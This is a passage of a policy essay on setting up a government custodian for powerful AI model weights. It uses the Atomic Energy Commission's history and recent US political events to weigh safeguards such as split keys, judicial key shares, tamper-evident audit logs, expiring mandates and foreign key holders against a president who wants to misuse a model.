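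The Atomic Energy Commission lost custody because presidents and Congress lawfully gave its powers away over 20 years. Each step had a plausible reason, such as a war or cheaper electricity. An AI custodian would hear similar reasons from generals and companies. If its founding law let the president take models for national defence, a president would probably do so in the first serious crisis. The law should also make a different body responsible for promoting AI from the start.

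This is only one Cold War case, so it doesn't prove that every custodian drifts. Not every step was a mistake, either. The United States has not used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and reactors eventually got a regulator with no other duties.

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) case is an even weaker guide to how fast custody of software would weaken. Inspectors could weigh leased uranium and the government could take it back, but a company that received unsealed model weights for a day could keep a copy forever. On the other hand, a key to sealed weights can expire overnight, whereas Truman could not disable a bomb core once the Air Force had it. The AEC never had to compete with foreign suppliers giving away plutonium, but an AI custodian would have to compete with free models.

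President Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, in June 2025 without giving a cause. After *Slaughter*, the remaining commissioners can expect little help from the courts if he dismisses them too.

### The American testing centre in 2026

A custodian's testers would need to be as independent as its key holders. The Commerce Department's testing centre has a small budget and almost none of a central bank's protections. According to the Associated Press, it hired a director in April 2026 and dismissed them within days. The next director resigned after a few months, and the head of the centre's parent institute has been filling in.

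Congress began asking in August why the centre had suddenly stopped publishing its AI safety reports. Even OpenAI, whose models the centre might test, has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

Some critics fear that having the centre's staff report informally to a White House office, as requested, could let officials change or bury findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to Trump could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money. Both could happen. A president may listen more to testers who work near him, but if they report to him privately, the public can't tell whether he followed their advice. The former officials who described the request spoke anonymously, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the centre, so it's hard to know how much has changed.

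Trump has put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force, whose members include Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice objects that this treats model safety as a matter of national security, which calls for secrecy, and pushes aside consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. A custodian in the same part of the government would find it hard to publish its decisions.

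Private testers can't fill the gap, because AI companies can limit their access or do without them. The ruling in *Slaughter* suggests that an independent testing office would be better placed inside Congress. The office could publish its results without the president's approval, and he couldn't dismiss its director. It would still need access to companies' models, and Congress might have to subpoena those that refused.

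### Safeguards against a determined president

Suppose a president wants to use a custodian's best model within a month to search for damaging material about opposition politicians. He obeys final court orders, but until one is issued he uses every power he has, and he doesn't mind losing a lawsuit next year.

Splitting the key among several holders would help only if the president couldn't control enough of them, and American law makes it hard to put the holders in separate branches of government. In 1991 the Supreme Court struck down a board of members of Congress who could veto decisions about Washington's airports. A congressional key holder with power over private companies would probably face the same objection. Judges are a safer choice because they already approve search warrants and some secret surveillance. To get a judge's share of the key, the president's officials would have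 to state a purpose, and they would have to lie if the real one was improper.

The developer could hold another share. The president could threaten its contracts, as Hegseth threatened Anthropic's, but he would then need the company to give in within the month. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) also proposes dividing power over AI among several institutions, but it limits its proposals to liberal democracies and notes that checks and balances depend on a political system that can distribute power. A judge's share would add no protection in a country where the leader already controls the judges.

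A purely legal ban on the custodian using models itself would be weak. The president could keep replacing the director until one agreed to use them, or have his lawyers write an opinion that the ban did not apply to national security. A technical limit is stronger, because a custodian with only some of the key shares and no chips of its own couldn't run the model even if its director obeyed the president. However, government agencies would ask for exemptions, and the history of the AEC suggests that an exemption for defence would grow. The president could also buy a similar model from a willing company, but the ban would at least ensure that setting up a custodian had not made it easier for him to get one.

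Outside auditors can't stop a president, but they can make it harder to act secretly. Auditors inside the executive branch are easy to remove. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, the officials who investigate waste and abuse in government departments, without giving Congress the 30 days' notice that the law requires. A judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not give the inspectors their jobs back. The head of the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, serves a 15-year term and is removable only by Congress.

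Each time the custodian released a key, its computers could automatically send the auditors a record. If every record included a hash of the one before, anyone who deleted or altered a record would break the chain, and the auditors would notice. This would make it hard for the president to hide that he had used the model, even if he refused to explain why.

Auditors also need information from the staff. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests a channel for dissent in which a representative argues a worried employee's case so that the employee can stay anonymous. The project would have to resolve the complaint. She would also extend legal whistleblower protection to employees who reasonably believed that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely. These measures might expose the president's search within days. Whether that stopped him would depend on how Congress, the courts and voters reacted.

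An expiry date would make it easier for Congress to take back the custodian's powers. Justice Neil Gorsuch warned in *Slaughter* that Congress may need a veto-proof majority to take powers back from an agency, because a president will probably veto any law that reduces his control. If everyone votes, that means 290 of the 435 House members and 67 of the 100 senators. If the custodian's powers expired every three years, 218 House members could end them by refusing to renew the law.

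This wouldn't help against a president in his first month, or one whose party would vote for renewal. The law would also have to specify what happened to the keys when it expired. If developers immediately regained access to every dangerous model, legislators would be afraid to let the law lapse, however badly the custodian had behaved. It might be better to keep the most dangerous models locked for another six months while Congress set up a replacement.

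Shared ownership by several states is the only one of these safeguards that doesn't depend mainly on Americans whom the president can dismiss, prosecute or pressure. If the United States hosted the data centre but other countries held enough shares of the key to block decryption, police sent by the president would find only encrypted weights. He might get usable weights by seizing the machines while they were running the model, so they would need to erase the key as soon as anyone interfered with them. He could also withdraw from the treaty, but that wouldn't give him the other countries' shares. President Carter ended a defence treaty with Taiwan without the Senate's approval, and in 1979 the Supreme Court declined to stop him.

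This protection would require Americans to let foreign governments block the use of models that American companies had built. Congress would probably resist, although smaller countries already live with a similar dependence on the United States. The foreign shares would also protect only existing models. A president with control of 145,000 chips and enough willing researchers could have a new one trained in about 100 days.
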